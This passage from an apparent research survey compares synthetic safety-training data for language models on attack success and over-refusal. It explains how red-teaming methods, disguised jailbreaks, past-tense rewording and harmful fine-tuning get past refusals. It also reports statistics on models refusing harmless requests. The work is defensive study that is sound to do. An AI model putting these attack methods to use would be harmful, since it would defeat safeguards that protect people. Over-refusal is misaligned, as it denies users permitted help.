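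The questions in these sets were chosen because models tend to misjudge them, so a model that refuses half of them will refuse far fewer ordinary requests. Refusal rates on these sets are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often users will be refused unnecessarily.

### A refusal, a reason, or both

Most of the safe answers in Bianchi and colleagues' data consist of an apologetic refusal followed by a reason. To find out what each part contributes, Kim and Kim had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the answers in 256 of these examples in several forms, leaving the requests unchanged. They mixed each version with 1,024 general instructions and ran SFT on four base models with each mixture. Llama 3.3 70B also judged the results. The table gives the compliance rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

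| Form of the safe answers | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Refusal, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

These models had ASRs between 2% and 4% on AdvBench, which alone gives no grounds for choosing between them. On XSTest, the model trained on refusals and reasons turned down 61% of the harmless questions, while the one trained on reasons alone turned down 29%. The other three model families showed the same pattern, as did models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Reasons cut to one sentence worked about as well as the full ones, so the shorter training answers aren't the cause of the refusal-only model's results.

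Larger amounts of data widened the gap. With 2,048 safety examples instead of 256, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 16% of XSTest's harmless questions when the training answers were bare refusals, but with 70% when they were reasons. Compliance on AdvBench was 1% and 2%, respectively. So the kind of answer partly determines how much over-refusal additional safety data causes. However, reasons didn't fully prevent over-refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B, whose compliance with the harmless questions fell from 65% to 54% as the amount of reason-only data grew.

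The fixed opening seems to cause the low compliance more than the refusal itself does. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal from the beginning of the answer to the end, compliance on XSTest rose from 39% to 60%. Using 15 different wordings for the refusal raised it to 55%. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every reason-only answer lowered compliance from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. If all the harmful requests in the training data get the same opening, a model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains an alarming word, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening.

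Another test traced the effect to single words. The researchers added a refusal only to the 50 or so training answers whose requests contained a particular word. When the word was "steal", the model's compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 64% to 52%, and when it was "shoot", compliance fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance for most other words hardly changed, except that compliance with questions about money fell from 60% to 42% or less whichever word the researchers had chosen. With 50 questions per word, each of these rates is uncertain by more than 10 points, but the pattern was the same in all four model families.

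The judge probably makes the difference between refusals and reasons look larger than it is. For harmless questions, Kim and Kim instructed it to count any answer with an apology or disclaimer as a refusal, even if the answer went on to help. A model trained on apologies will give more answers of this kind. The judge agreed well with people, but the researchers checked this only on answers from the reason-only model. For those answers, the compliance rate on XSTest was 71% under the strict instructions, 74% according to people, and 81% under the more lenient instructions used for harmful requests. It is not known how much the lenient instructions would have raised the 39%, but only a large increase would close the gap.

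### Whether reasons and harmless look-alikes avoid the cost

Any claim that rests on ASR alone is open to the serious objection that the model may also be refusing harmless requests. This over-refusal may be a defect of crude data, which a team could avoid by training on reasons or by adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The results of training on reasons are encouraging, but some over-refusal remains.

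*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of giving reasons before refusals, using 15 base models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. The training data contained 1,800 general instructions and 200 harmful requests with refusals, and came in three versions. Two of them included a short reflection on the request before the refusal, written by the model itself in one version and by GPT-4 in the other. The table shows compliance rates averaged over the 15 models.

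| Safety answers | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench, harder subset (harmless) | XSTest (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without reflection | 74% | 51% | 3% | 4% |
| With the model's own reflection | 85% | 60% | 5% | 6% |
| With GPT-4's reflection | 91% | 65% | 4% | 4% |

GPT-4's reflections removed about two thirds of the refusals on XSTest and barely reduced safety. On OR-Bench, the models still refused about a third of the harmless prompts. All three versions contained safety data, so the results don't show how many of those refusals the data caused. Si and colleagues also conclude that larger models benefit more. Some larger models did improve more, but with GPT-4's reflections the 70B models of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 complied with 88% and 86% of XSTest's harmless questions, while the 8B models complied with 92%.

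These answers still included the apology but put it after the reflection, so the improvement fits Kim and Kim's finding that a refusal does less damage at the end of an answer. However, with plain refusals, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 78% of XSTest's harmless questions in this experiment and with less than half in Kim and Kim's. Si and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases and then had people check the answers, and safety examples made up 10% of their data, compared with 20% of Kim and Kim's. Like ASRs, over-refusal rates from different papers aren't comparable.

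The training method could explain why a stronger model's text helped here but worked so badly in Wang and colleagues' experiment. SFT has no rejected answer, so the target model cannot use the difference between GPT-4's style and its own as a shortcut, as it can in DPO.

A model that explains itself could in principle be easier to talk into a harmful answer. On MaliciousInstruct, Kim and Kim's reason-only models did somewhat worse than those trained on refusals with reasons. With 512 examples, the compliance rates for Mistral 7B were 12% and 3%. But the difference varied as the training data grew, and with 256 examples it nearly disappeared when GPT-5.1 was the judge. The difference may arise because answers without an explicit refusal are harder to classify. On four sets that include jailbreaks, the two kinds of model performed about the same, with average compliance of 20% and 21% for Llama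 3.1 8B.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, found that safety data worked much better when it included step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They trained Llama 2 7B on data with and without the reasoning. The mean ASR over plain and disguised requests was 7.6% with reasoning and 26.0% without, and scores on general tasks were about the same. Those scores don't rule out over-refusal, since the large Llama model trained on Egida kept its average on ordinary tests while refusing a third of the prompts in OR-Bench. In about 15% of the failures, the reasoning didn't match the answer, for example when sound reasoning was followed by a harmful answer.

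The best evidence for harmless look-alikes comes from the WildJailbreak experiment. Adding them to the training data nearly eliminated refusals of disguised harmless requests and raised the ASR on disguised harmful ones by only 1.5 points, which is a very good tradeoff for most purposes. However, the harmless test requests came from the same generator as the training data, so the result doesn't show that the model would do equally well on XSTest or OR-Bench.

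None of these experiments combines the two remedies, so it isn't known whether harmless look-alikes would remove the refusals that remain after training on reasons. Adding reasons takes much less work than adding look-alikes, because it only changes the answers to requests that a team already has, whereas the harmless half of the WildJailbreak mixture added 100,000 examples.

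## Tests on attacks like and unlike the training data

WildJailbreak's disguised test prompts, both harmful and harmless, came from the same generator as its training data. A model trained on such data may learn to refuse anything with that generator's usual phrasing and tricks without becoming much safer against other attacks. Researchers check for this with held-out attacks, test prompts whose topic, attack style or generator was not included in the safety data. Some held-out attacks differ from the training data much more than others.

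### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest falls in ASR from synthetic safety data. Its method searches for prompts that draw harmful answers from a particular model and stores them in a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten attack styles, such as role play. A language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit a second cell, and the target model answers the new prompt. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the second cell, and the prompt with the more harmful answer stays. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid got harmful answers.

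The team ran the search 15 times, producing 15 grids with 1,500 prompts in total. It used 12 grids for training and three for testing. A larger Llama model wrote refusals to the training prompts, and the team used them for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2-chat 7B. On the 300 test prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 95% to 0.7% with Llama Guard.

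None of the 300 test prompts appeared in the training data, but all of them resembled prompts that did. Every grid has the same 100 cells, so each test prompt shared its kind of harm and attack style with 12 training prompts. The same model also wrote both sets of prompts to exploit the same target. (Egida's test, by contrast, held out whole topics and styles.) The 0.3% therefore shows that the model learned to refuse this generator's prompts, which is a much narrower result than resistance to attacks in general.

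Samvelyan and colleagues also tested PAIR, an older attack in which a language model keeps rewriting one request until the target complies, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Its attack success rate fell from 14% to zero. The 14% appears to count 14 successful prompts, which covered only 11 of the 100 requests. PAIR was already a weak attack on this model, so there was little room for improvement, and zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

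The most informative test was a new search for attacks against the tuned model. After 2,000 rounds, 39% of the prompts in the new grid got harmful answers. This was a large improvement on the 92% before tuning, but still far above the earlier 0.3%. Attackers who adapt to a tuned model generally succeed much more often than its ASR on a fixed prompt set suggests. The researchers expect that alternating between searching and training would make the model safer still, but they didn't test this.

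The training data contained only refusals. Scores on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test fell by less than one point, but the main results don't include a test for over-refusal.

### Prompts kept because they worked

A search like this keeps prompts that got harmful answers, and some of them may have succeeded by chance. Suppose a team tries many prompts once each, every prompt has a 30% chance of success, and the team keeps only those that succeed. The ASR on the kept prompts is 100%, but if the team sends them to the same model again, only about 30% will succeed. If the team trained the model in between and used the first answers as its baseline, it would report a fall of about 70 points even if the training had no effect.

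The size of this selection effect depends on how much the prompts differ. A prompt with a success rate of *p* has a probability of *p* of surviving the first try, so strong prompts make up a larger share of those that remain. Their average success rate on a second try is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the success rates before selection. If every prompt has a rate of 30%, the variance is zero and the second try gives 30%. If half the prompts have a rate of 10% and half have 50%, the mean is still 30%, but the second try gives 43%. If 30% of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the second try gives 100% and there is no false reduction.

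A team can avoid the problem by calculating the starting ASR from new answers by the untuned model. This doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A harmful answer may then depend on small details of the model that any further training would change, so the team also needs a control copy trained on harmless examples.

Chance explains at most part of the Rainbow Teaming result. When Samvelyan and colleagues sent prompts back to Llama 2-chat 7B, 95% got at least one harmful answer in four tries, according to Llama Guard. If every prompt had the same success rate, that rate would be about 53% per try, since 1 − (1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.95. Any variation between prompts would make the average higher. So even if the starting ASR of 95% came entirely from selected answers, chance could account for no more than about 42 percentage points of the fall to 0.7%.

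New answers don't remove a second kind of selection, which comes from fitting the prompts to one model. The same experiment includes a clear example, again with four tries per prompt:

| Model that the search attacked | ASR on Llama 2-chat 7B | ASR on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 96% |

Mistral looks 31 points safer than Llama in the first row but 95 points less safe in the second, because the prompts in each row come from a search for one model's weaknesses and make that model look worse. The same bias affects a before-and-after comparison if all the prompts come from a search against the untuned model. Searching again after the tuning removes most of this bias, so the fall from 92% to 39% measures the training's effect more fairly than the fall to 0.3%.

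### Training on one generator and testing on another

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2B, on prompts from different generators and tested each copy against all of them. The generators were versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model:

- The imitation generator learned to write prompts like 3,003 existing ones from AdvBench and from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data.
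- The example-based generator saw five existing prompts each time and wrote another.
- REINFORCE, a standard method of learning from rewards, earned a reward for each harmful answer and ended up writing almost the same prompt every time.
- GFlowNet training also rewards success, but it teaches the generator to produce many different successful prompts instead of only the best one.
- The two-stage generator was a new copy of GPT-2 that learned from the successful prompts found during GFlowNet training.

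Each generator wrote 1,024 prompts. Gemma wrote the refusals, following an instruction to refuse. The team then trained a separate copy of Gemma on each set. The table gives the ASR of four of the attacks on each copy, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Source of the training prompts | Example-based attack | GFlowNet attack | Two-stage attack | REINFORCE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 18% | 12% | 85% | 98% |
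| Imitation | 19% | 12% | 92% | 0% |
| Example-based | 15% | 11% | 83% | 0% |
| REINFORCE | 17% | 11% | 81% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 18% | 11% | 88% | 0% |
| Two-stage | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

A sixth generator produced no successful prompts. The table omits the copy trained on its prompts because the published results for that copy mostly repeat the untuned model's figures. The paper gives two ASRs for the example-based attack on the untuned model, 18% and 27%, and the table uses the lower one.

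Only the two-stage data made a substantial difference across the attacks. It reduced the ASR of the two-stage attack by 96% and that of the GFlowNet and example-based attacks by more than 90%. Lee and colleagues credit the diversity of the prompts. But the two-stage prompts were also more successful, with about 870 getting harmful answers from the untuned model, compared with about 120 of the first-stage GFlowNet prompts. A model probably learns little from refusals to prompts it already refuses. Nearly all of REINFORCE's prompts succeeded too, but training on them hardly reduced the ASR of the other attacks, so the prompts seem to have needed to be both successful and varied.

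The last column shows an extreme case of fitting prompts to one model. The REINFORCE attack's success rate fell from 98% to zero on every copy, including copies that were almost as vulnerable as before to every other attack. Its prompts had also failed completely on nine of ten other models. Testing only against this attack would therefore have shown a 98-point reduction even for data that gave almost no protection against the others.

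The two-stage data also worked against other generators, which is encouraging, but the attacks had a lot in common. All the generators used GPT-2 and drew on the same 3,003 prompts, and the GFlowNet attack was the first stage of the two-stage method. Nobody retrained the generators against the tuned copies.

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, tested a model on attacks that differed more from its training data. They had Mistral Large write harmful requests from the point of view of invented people, many of them technical professionals. A verifier model predicted how many of six target models would give a harmful answer to each request. The 820 requests predicted to get harmful answers from all six became AutoRed-Hard, and the 6,342 predicted to get them from five became AutoRed-Medium. The team then trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 AutoRed-Medium requests paired with refusals by GPT-4o,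 mixed with 7,000 general examples.

On AutoRed-Hard, the ASR fell from 70.4% to 0.4%, or from 577 harmful answers to 3. The team also tested the model on three collections from other sources, including BeaverTails and ReNeLLM. On BeaverTails, which contains plain requests, the ASR fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. On ReNeLLM, whose jailbreaks hide requests inside tasks such as completing code or a table, it fell from 44.6% to 19.4%. The paper reports this as a 25.2% decline, but it is a drop of 25.2 percentage points, or 57% in relative terms.

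On CodeChameleon, another set of jailbreaks that use code, the ASR rose from 2.6% to 3.7%. These percentages would match 21 and 30 harmful answers to 820 prompts. The difference could well be due to chance, but there is no sign that the training helped with this attack.

Llama 3 8B was one of the six models whose answers the team used to train the verifier, so selection may have raised its starting ASR on AutoRed-Hard. The effect is probably small, because the verifier scored the text of each request instead of relying on a single answer, and AutoRed-Hard had even higher ASRs on Llama 3 70B (81%) and GPT-4o (82%), which weren't used in the selection. The tuned model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.2 to 7.0. Diao and colleagues didn't report an over-refusal test for the tuned model.

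### Plain requests from other prompt sets

Some researchers call any prompt set other than the source of their training data "out-of-distribution", even if its requests are plainer. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) uses the term this way in its tests of refusal-aware injection, a method of producing the rejected answers for preference training. The method detects when a model is about to refuse and steers it into a harmful answer. That answer becomes the rejected one, and the model's ordinary refusal becomes the preferred one. A safety classifier then checks that each pair contains one safe and one harmful answer.

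The researchers drew 2,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic dataset. With the resulting preference pairs, they used SimPO, a method related to DPO, to train Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Alpaca that already had some safety training. They tested both models, without adding jailbreaks, on 217 other prompts from the Anthropic dataset and on JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. They used StrongREJECT's evaluator to judge the answers.

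The paper reports that Alpaca's average harmful rate fell from 37.14% to 7.63%. The first figure seems slightly wrong, because the four rates behind it average 37.64%. More importantly, the average combines the familiar Anthropic prompts with three other sets. The rate fell from 10.1% to 0.5% on the Anthropic prompts, while the average for the other three sets fell from 46.8% to 10.0%.

Mistral's results are more surprising, because it improved more on the unfamiliar sets. Its rate on the Anthropic prompts fell by a third, from 16.6% to 11.1%, while its average on the other sets fell by more than half, from 41.6% to 18.8%. This is probably because JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench contain many direct requests for obvious harm, which a model can easily learn to recognise, whereas many of the Anthropic prompts are less clear-cut.

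The test prompts were not chosen for their success against these models, so the selection effect doesn't apply to them. However, the results come from models that had a lot of room to improve. Chae and colleagues left Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 out of the training experiment because already well-guarded models would show less benefit. Llama 3.1 8B's average harmful rate on similar sets was only 2.15%, so it couldn't have improved by 30 points.

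The method used to produce the rejected answers also mattered. With rejected answers from GPTFuzzer, an existing jailbreak method, Alpaca's average rate of harmful answers was still 31%. Those from another method, emulated disalignment, lowered Alpaca's rate to 10.5% but raised Mistral's from 35% to 41%. Scores on three general tests barely changed, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

In *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe ReverseGen, which trains a generator to find prompts on which a target model fails. After three rounds of training, one generator got harmful answers from the model Vicuna 7B on 88% of its prompts. The team kept 8,890 successful prompts, had Vicuna write safe answers to them, and added the same amount of ordinary helpful data.

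Unlike the training prompts, the test prompts were not selected for their success. The test set similar to the training data had 1,063 prompts from the dataset that supplied the generator's first examples. The other two test sets were AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, both used without jailbreaks. For comparison, the researchers trained Vicuna on prompts from a generator trained to write harmful requests but not to find failures.

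| Training data for Vicuna 7B | Familiar prompts | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.4% | 3.5% | 24% |
| Ordinary generator | 2.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| Failure-seeking generator | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0% |

The failure-seeking data gave the lowest ASRs, but the ordinary data achieved about 78% of the same reduction in average ASR. It probably used far fewer examples, because the team kept only successful prompts and the ordinary generator succeeded about 5% of the time. On AdvBench, the two differed by only two harmful answers out of 520. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller generator, the ordinary data did slightly better on the familiar prompts. These tests give little evidence that searching for a model's failures is worth the effort, although harder tests might show a larger difference.

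### Familiar and held-out attacks side by side

The table compares the reductions in these studies. A negative number means that the ASR rose.

| Safety data and model | Test prompts | ASR before | ASR after | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, Llama 2-chat 7B | Familiar: same search method | 92% | 0.3% | 91.7 | 99.7% |
| | Held out: PAIR | 14% | 0% | 14 | 100% |
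| Two-stage GFlowNet, Gemma 2B | Familiar: same generator | 85.2% | 3.8% | 81.4 | 96% |
| | Held out: example-based generator | 18.3% | 1.7% | 16.6 | 91% |
| AutoRed, Llama 3 8B | Familiar: AutoRed-Hard | 70.4% | 0.4% | 70.0 | 99% |
| | Held out: ReNeLLM | 44.6% | 19.4% | 25.2 | 57% |
| | Held out: CodeChameleon | 2.6% | 3.7% | −1.1 | −43% |
| Refusal-aware injection, Alpaca | Familiar: Anthropic prompts | 10.1% | 0.5% | 9.7 | 95% |
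| | Held out: mean of three sets | 46.8% | 10.0% | 36.8 | 79% |
| Refusal-aware injection, Mistral 7B | Familiar: Anthropic prompts | 16.6% | 11.1% | 5.5 | 33% |
| | Held out: mean of three sets | 41.6% | 18.8% | 22.8 | 55% |
| ReverseGen, Vicuna 7B | Familiar: same source as the first examples | 5.4% | 1.6% | 3.8 | 70% |
| | Held out: mean of AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct | 13.7% | 0.2% | 13.5 | 99% |

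Percentage-point reductions are hard to compare because the starting ASRs differ so much. Prompts found by searching against the model start with an ASR near 90%, so their ASR can fall by more points than that of any ordinary prompt set.

The relative reductions show that safety training often works well on prompts from a new source, but much less reliably when the new prompts hide the request in an unfamiliar way, as ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon do. WildJailbreak's plain data had the same weakness against disguised requests. PAIR is the exception in the table, although its low starting ASR makes it a weak test. To judge a result labeled "held-out", readers therefore need to know whether the test changes the topic, the generator or the form of the request.

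### Requests in the past tense

Safety training can also fail on much simpler changes than hiding the request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 reword the 100 JailbreakBench requests as questions about the past. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer was harmful. The table gives the results for four of the ten models they tested, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column gives the results when the requests were reworded as questions about the future.

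| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Part of the increase comes from making 20 attempts. With a single attempt, the past tense gave an ASR of 57% on GPT-4o, so the rewording alone raised it by about 56 points. The 20-attempt figure also depends on the judge, and was 65% with a Llama 3 judge instead of 88%. Many of the answers from o1-preview were too general to help an attacker much. Even with these caveats, the change is very large for such a small edit.

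The researchers didn't search for wordings that suited a particular model, so selective wording can't explain these results. They suggest that models may treat questions about history as less harmful, or that the safety data may have contained more requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, which would be a gap in the training data.

Training a model against one attack also didn't protect it from past-tense requests. R2D2's developers trained it specifically to resist Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that adds optimised text to a request. Its ASR was 23% on direct requests and 98% in the past tense. GPT-4o showed a similar contrast, though it isn't known to have had such training. GCG prompts built for another model had an ASR of 1% on GPT-4o, while past-tense requests reached 65% with the same judge. A developer who tested only the older GCG attack would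 have concluded that GPT-4o was almost completely safe.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. Each run mixed the same 394 examples with a different amount of ordinary conversation. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

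| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 74% appears to come from all 100 requests, because other figures for the untuned model are odd-numbered percentages, which a set of 50 can't produce. This makes the comparison slightly less exact, but it can't explain a fall to zero.

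A few hundred examples were therefore enough to close this gap once it was known. Over-refusal depended heavily on the rest of the training data. It was 6% when the 394 refusals made up 2% of about 19,700 examples, and 61% when the same refusals made up 30% of about 1,300. The test used the same kind of rewording as the training data, so it doesn't show whether the tuned model would refuse harmful requests reworded in the future tense or in some other simple way.

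## Whether the gain lasts and how deep it goes

Researchers measured nearly all the ASRs so far right after safety fine-tuning. These ASRs don't show how a model behaves after further training, and many users do train a finished assistant further, for instance to write database queries. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already tuned for safety, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model's ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

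Training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Training the same model to summarise chat conversations raised its ASR to 23.4%, and training it on database queries raised it to 15.4%, but mathematics problems raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma 7B's ASR started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% after training on any of the three datasets, so the loss of safety depends on the model as well as the data.

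### When the later data resembles the safety data

The choice of safety data may affect how much of the gain lasts. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested whether safety training wears off faster when the later training data resembles the safety data. The researchers trained the untuned Llama 2 7B on 52,000 general conversations mixed with safety examples, which paired harmful prompts from BeaverTails with answers by Llama 2 7B Chat.

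To measure similarity, the researchers compared a model's internal state at the end of each safety example with its state at the end of each later example. For every later dataset, they picked the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples, the same number of the least similar, and a random selection. They then trained a model on each selection, trained it again on the later data, and tested it on HEx-PHI. The table shows the share of answers that a safety classifier labeled harmful. For the third column, they also mixed 3% safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection into the later data.

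| Safety data | Before later training | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with 3% safety examples | After 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 31.7% | 75.3% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 23.0% | 66.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 17.3% | 69.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 21.7% | 64.0% |

The abstract reports that low similarity reduces the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. This figure is in percentage points. The third column shows a rate of 27.67% with the most similar safety data and 17.33% with the least similar, a relative reduction of 37%. This is the largest gap after later training on harmless data. In this case, the gap without the extra safety examples was 5 points, which could be chance on a test of this size. The larger Llama 2 13B also had a gap of 10.33 points after training on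 chat summaries without extra safety examples, but its two versions already differed by about 6 points before that training.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The least similar data gave the lower rate in 31 of 32 comparisons on the two Llama models. The exception is in the last column of the table, where that data did worse by 2.7 points.

However, similarity matters much less than the later training. Before that training, 5,000 random safety examples lowered the rate by 57 points compared with no safety data, but after training on Alpaca, the difference was 14 points. Using all 7,774 examples also protected the model better than choosing the 5,000 least similar ones, except when the later data included safety examples. A developer can choose dissimilar data only if it knows what the later data will look like.

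### Replaying synthetic safety data

Anyone who trains a model further can mix in safety examples, but developers rarely publish the ones they used. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model write substitutes by generating safety-related requests and answering them. They filtered out duplicates, nonsense and off-topic requests, then used a second model to check the answers for harmful content and replaced the harmful ones with safe answers. The resulting examples made up 10% of the later training data.

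The experiment covered four models and five harmless tasks in mathematics, language and medicine, with three runs of each combination. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on four safety test sets.

| Model | Task data only | With 10% replayed data | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 0.50% | 0.45 points | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 0.58% | 5.70 points | 91% |
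| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.41% | 10.70% | 5.71 points | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54% | 13.68% | 31.86 points | 70% |

Accuracy on the tasks mostly changed by less than 1 point. The main exception was Mistral, whose accuracy fell by 9 points on a pronoun test and by 4 on medical questions.

Another test on Llama 3 indicates that replay works mostly by teaching the model to refuse requests it had previously answered, rather than by rehearsing what it already knew. The harmful rate was 6.28% without replay and 5.91% when the model's own answers were replayed unchanged. Removing the harmful answers from the replayed data gave 4.99%, and replacing them with safe ones gave 0.58%. The results on WildJailbreak fit this explanation, since the model gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the benchmark's prompts before the mathematics training and to under 1% partway through it.

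This makes over-refusal a concern, but Fang and colleagues evaluated only task accuracy and harmful answers. In one of their examples of an answer that needed correcting, Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, a request many people would consider harmless. When the share of replay rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's harmful rate on WildJailbreak after the mathematics training rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

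### Repair with a single example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the damage from harmful training with as little data as possible. They trained three assistants on 100 harmful examples, then trained each one for ten passes on a single safety example, which paired a question about getting past security checks with a two-sentence refusal. The attack success rates (ASRs) are for HEx-PHI, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

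| Model | Original | After harmful training | After the single example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up with a lower ASR than they started with. The repair also worked after training on harmless data and on up to 1,000 harmful examples. Scores on the tasks the models had learned in between hardly changed.

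An algorithm chose the example from 256 candidates, and the choice made some difference. On Llama 2 7B Chat, three general refusals each lowered the attack success rate from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%, while a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with the gradient, the direction in which a training example would push the model's weights. The gradient for one general refusal overlapped heavily with the average gradient for all 256 candidates (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap). If most refusals push the weights the same way, repeating one of them ten times can have much of the same effect as training on hundreds. This also fits the earlier finding that a few hundred safety examples are often enough.

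### What the quick repair implies

A single question about security checks can't teach a model which requests about fraud, weapons or hate it should refuse. Some of the model's safety must have survived the harmful training, or the test is very easy to pass.

The ability to recognise harmful requests probably survived. If the repaired models had lost it and now refused at random, their scores on ordinary tasks would have collapsed. Studies of model internals also suggest that it survived. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a signal of harmfulness in a model's internal state becomes clearer as the model writes a harmful answer, provided that researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the state there. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work in which models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so training could break the link between them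 and leave the representation of harmfulness intact.

But a low ASR on plain requests is easy to produce. Qi and colleagues took the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which had no safety training, and made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". On HEx-PHI, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, because the models simply continued the apology as apologies usually continue. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports that forcing a refusal opening made 99% of answers on AdvBench safe but raised refusals of harmless JailbreakBench requests from 10% to 29%.

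One of Zhang and colleagues' results complicates this account. They trained some models to begin with a refusal and then help anyway, which gave ASRs of 96% to 100%. Training on the single example lowered these to between 0% and 19%. These models already opened with a refusal, so the example must restore more than an opening phrase. It may also teach the model to stop after refusing, since the training answer is only two sentences long.

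The data best support the view that the test detects a refusal habit, which harmful training can remove and one example can restore, while the model keeps its ability to recognise harm. They don't show that the repaired models are as safe as the originals, because the main tests didn't use jailbreaks on them. The reported measures also leave out over-refusal, a likely side effect of repeating one stock refusal.

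### How safety tuning separates harmful requests from harmless ones

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how a model learns to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. They mainly used small models trained on an artificial language, in which every input combines a task with something to perform it on. Neither part is harmful alone. For example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both fine, but designing a bomb is not. Safety fine-tuning taught the models to answer harmful combinations with a special empty token.

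The researchers recorded each layer's activations, the numbers that it passes on while the model processes an input. They averaged these over harmful inputs (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_S), then measured which average a new input *x* was closer to:

$$\tau(x)=\lVert a(x)-\mu_H\rVert-\lVert a(x)-\mu_S\rVert$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation for the new input, and the double bars denote distance. A positive τ means the input is closer to the harmless average. After safety fine-tuning, harmful and harmless inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the later layers. DPO separated them further than SFT did.

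The separation came from a small change to the weights that strongly affected harmful inputs and barely affected harmless ones. It pushed the harmful inputs in directions that the original weights hardly used. To check that the change caused the refusals, Jain and colleagues scaled it up and down. Scaling it beyond its trained size helped the SFT model resist jailbreaks without hurting its performance on harmless inputs.

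Disguised requests got through because their activations resembled those of harmless inputs, so the change in the weights barely affected them. Some disguises combined a harmful task with a harmless one, while others expressed a familiar harmful task with a token that the safety data had not included. The most successful disguise worked 97.2% of the time, even on a model trained with DPO. This offers a good explanation for why safety data made of plain requests protects so poorly against jailbreaks. The tuned model has learned to react to one region of its activation space, and a new disguise can produce activations outside that region.

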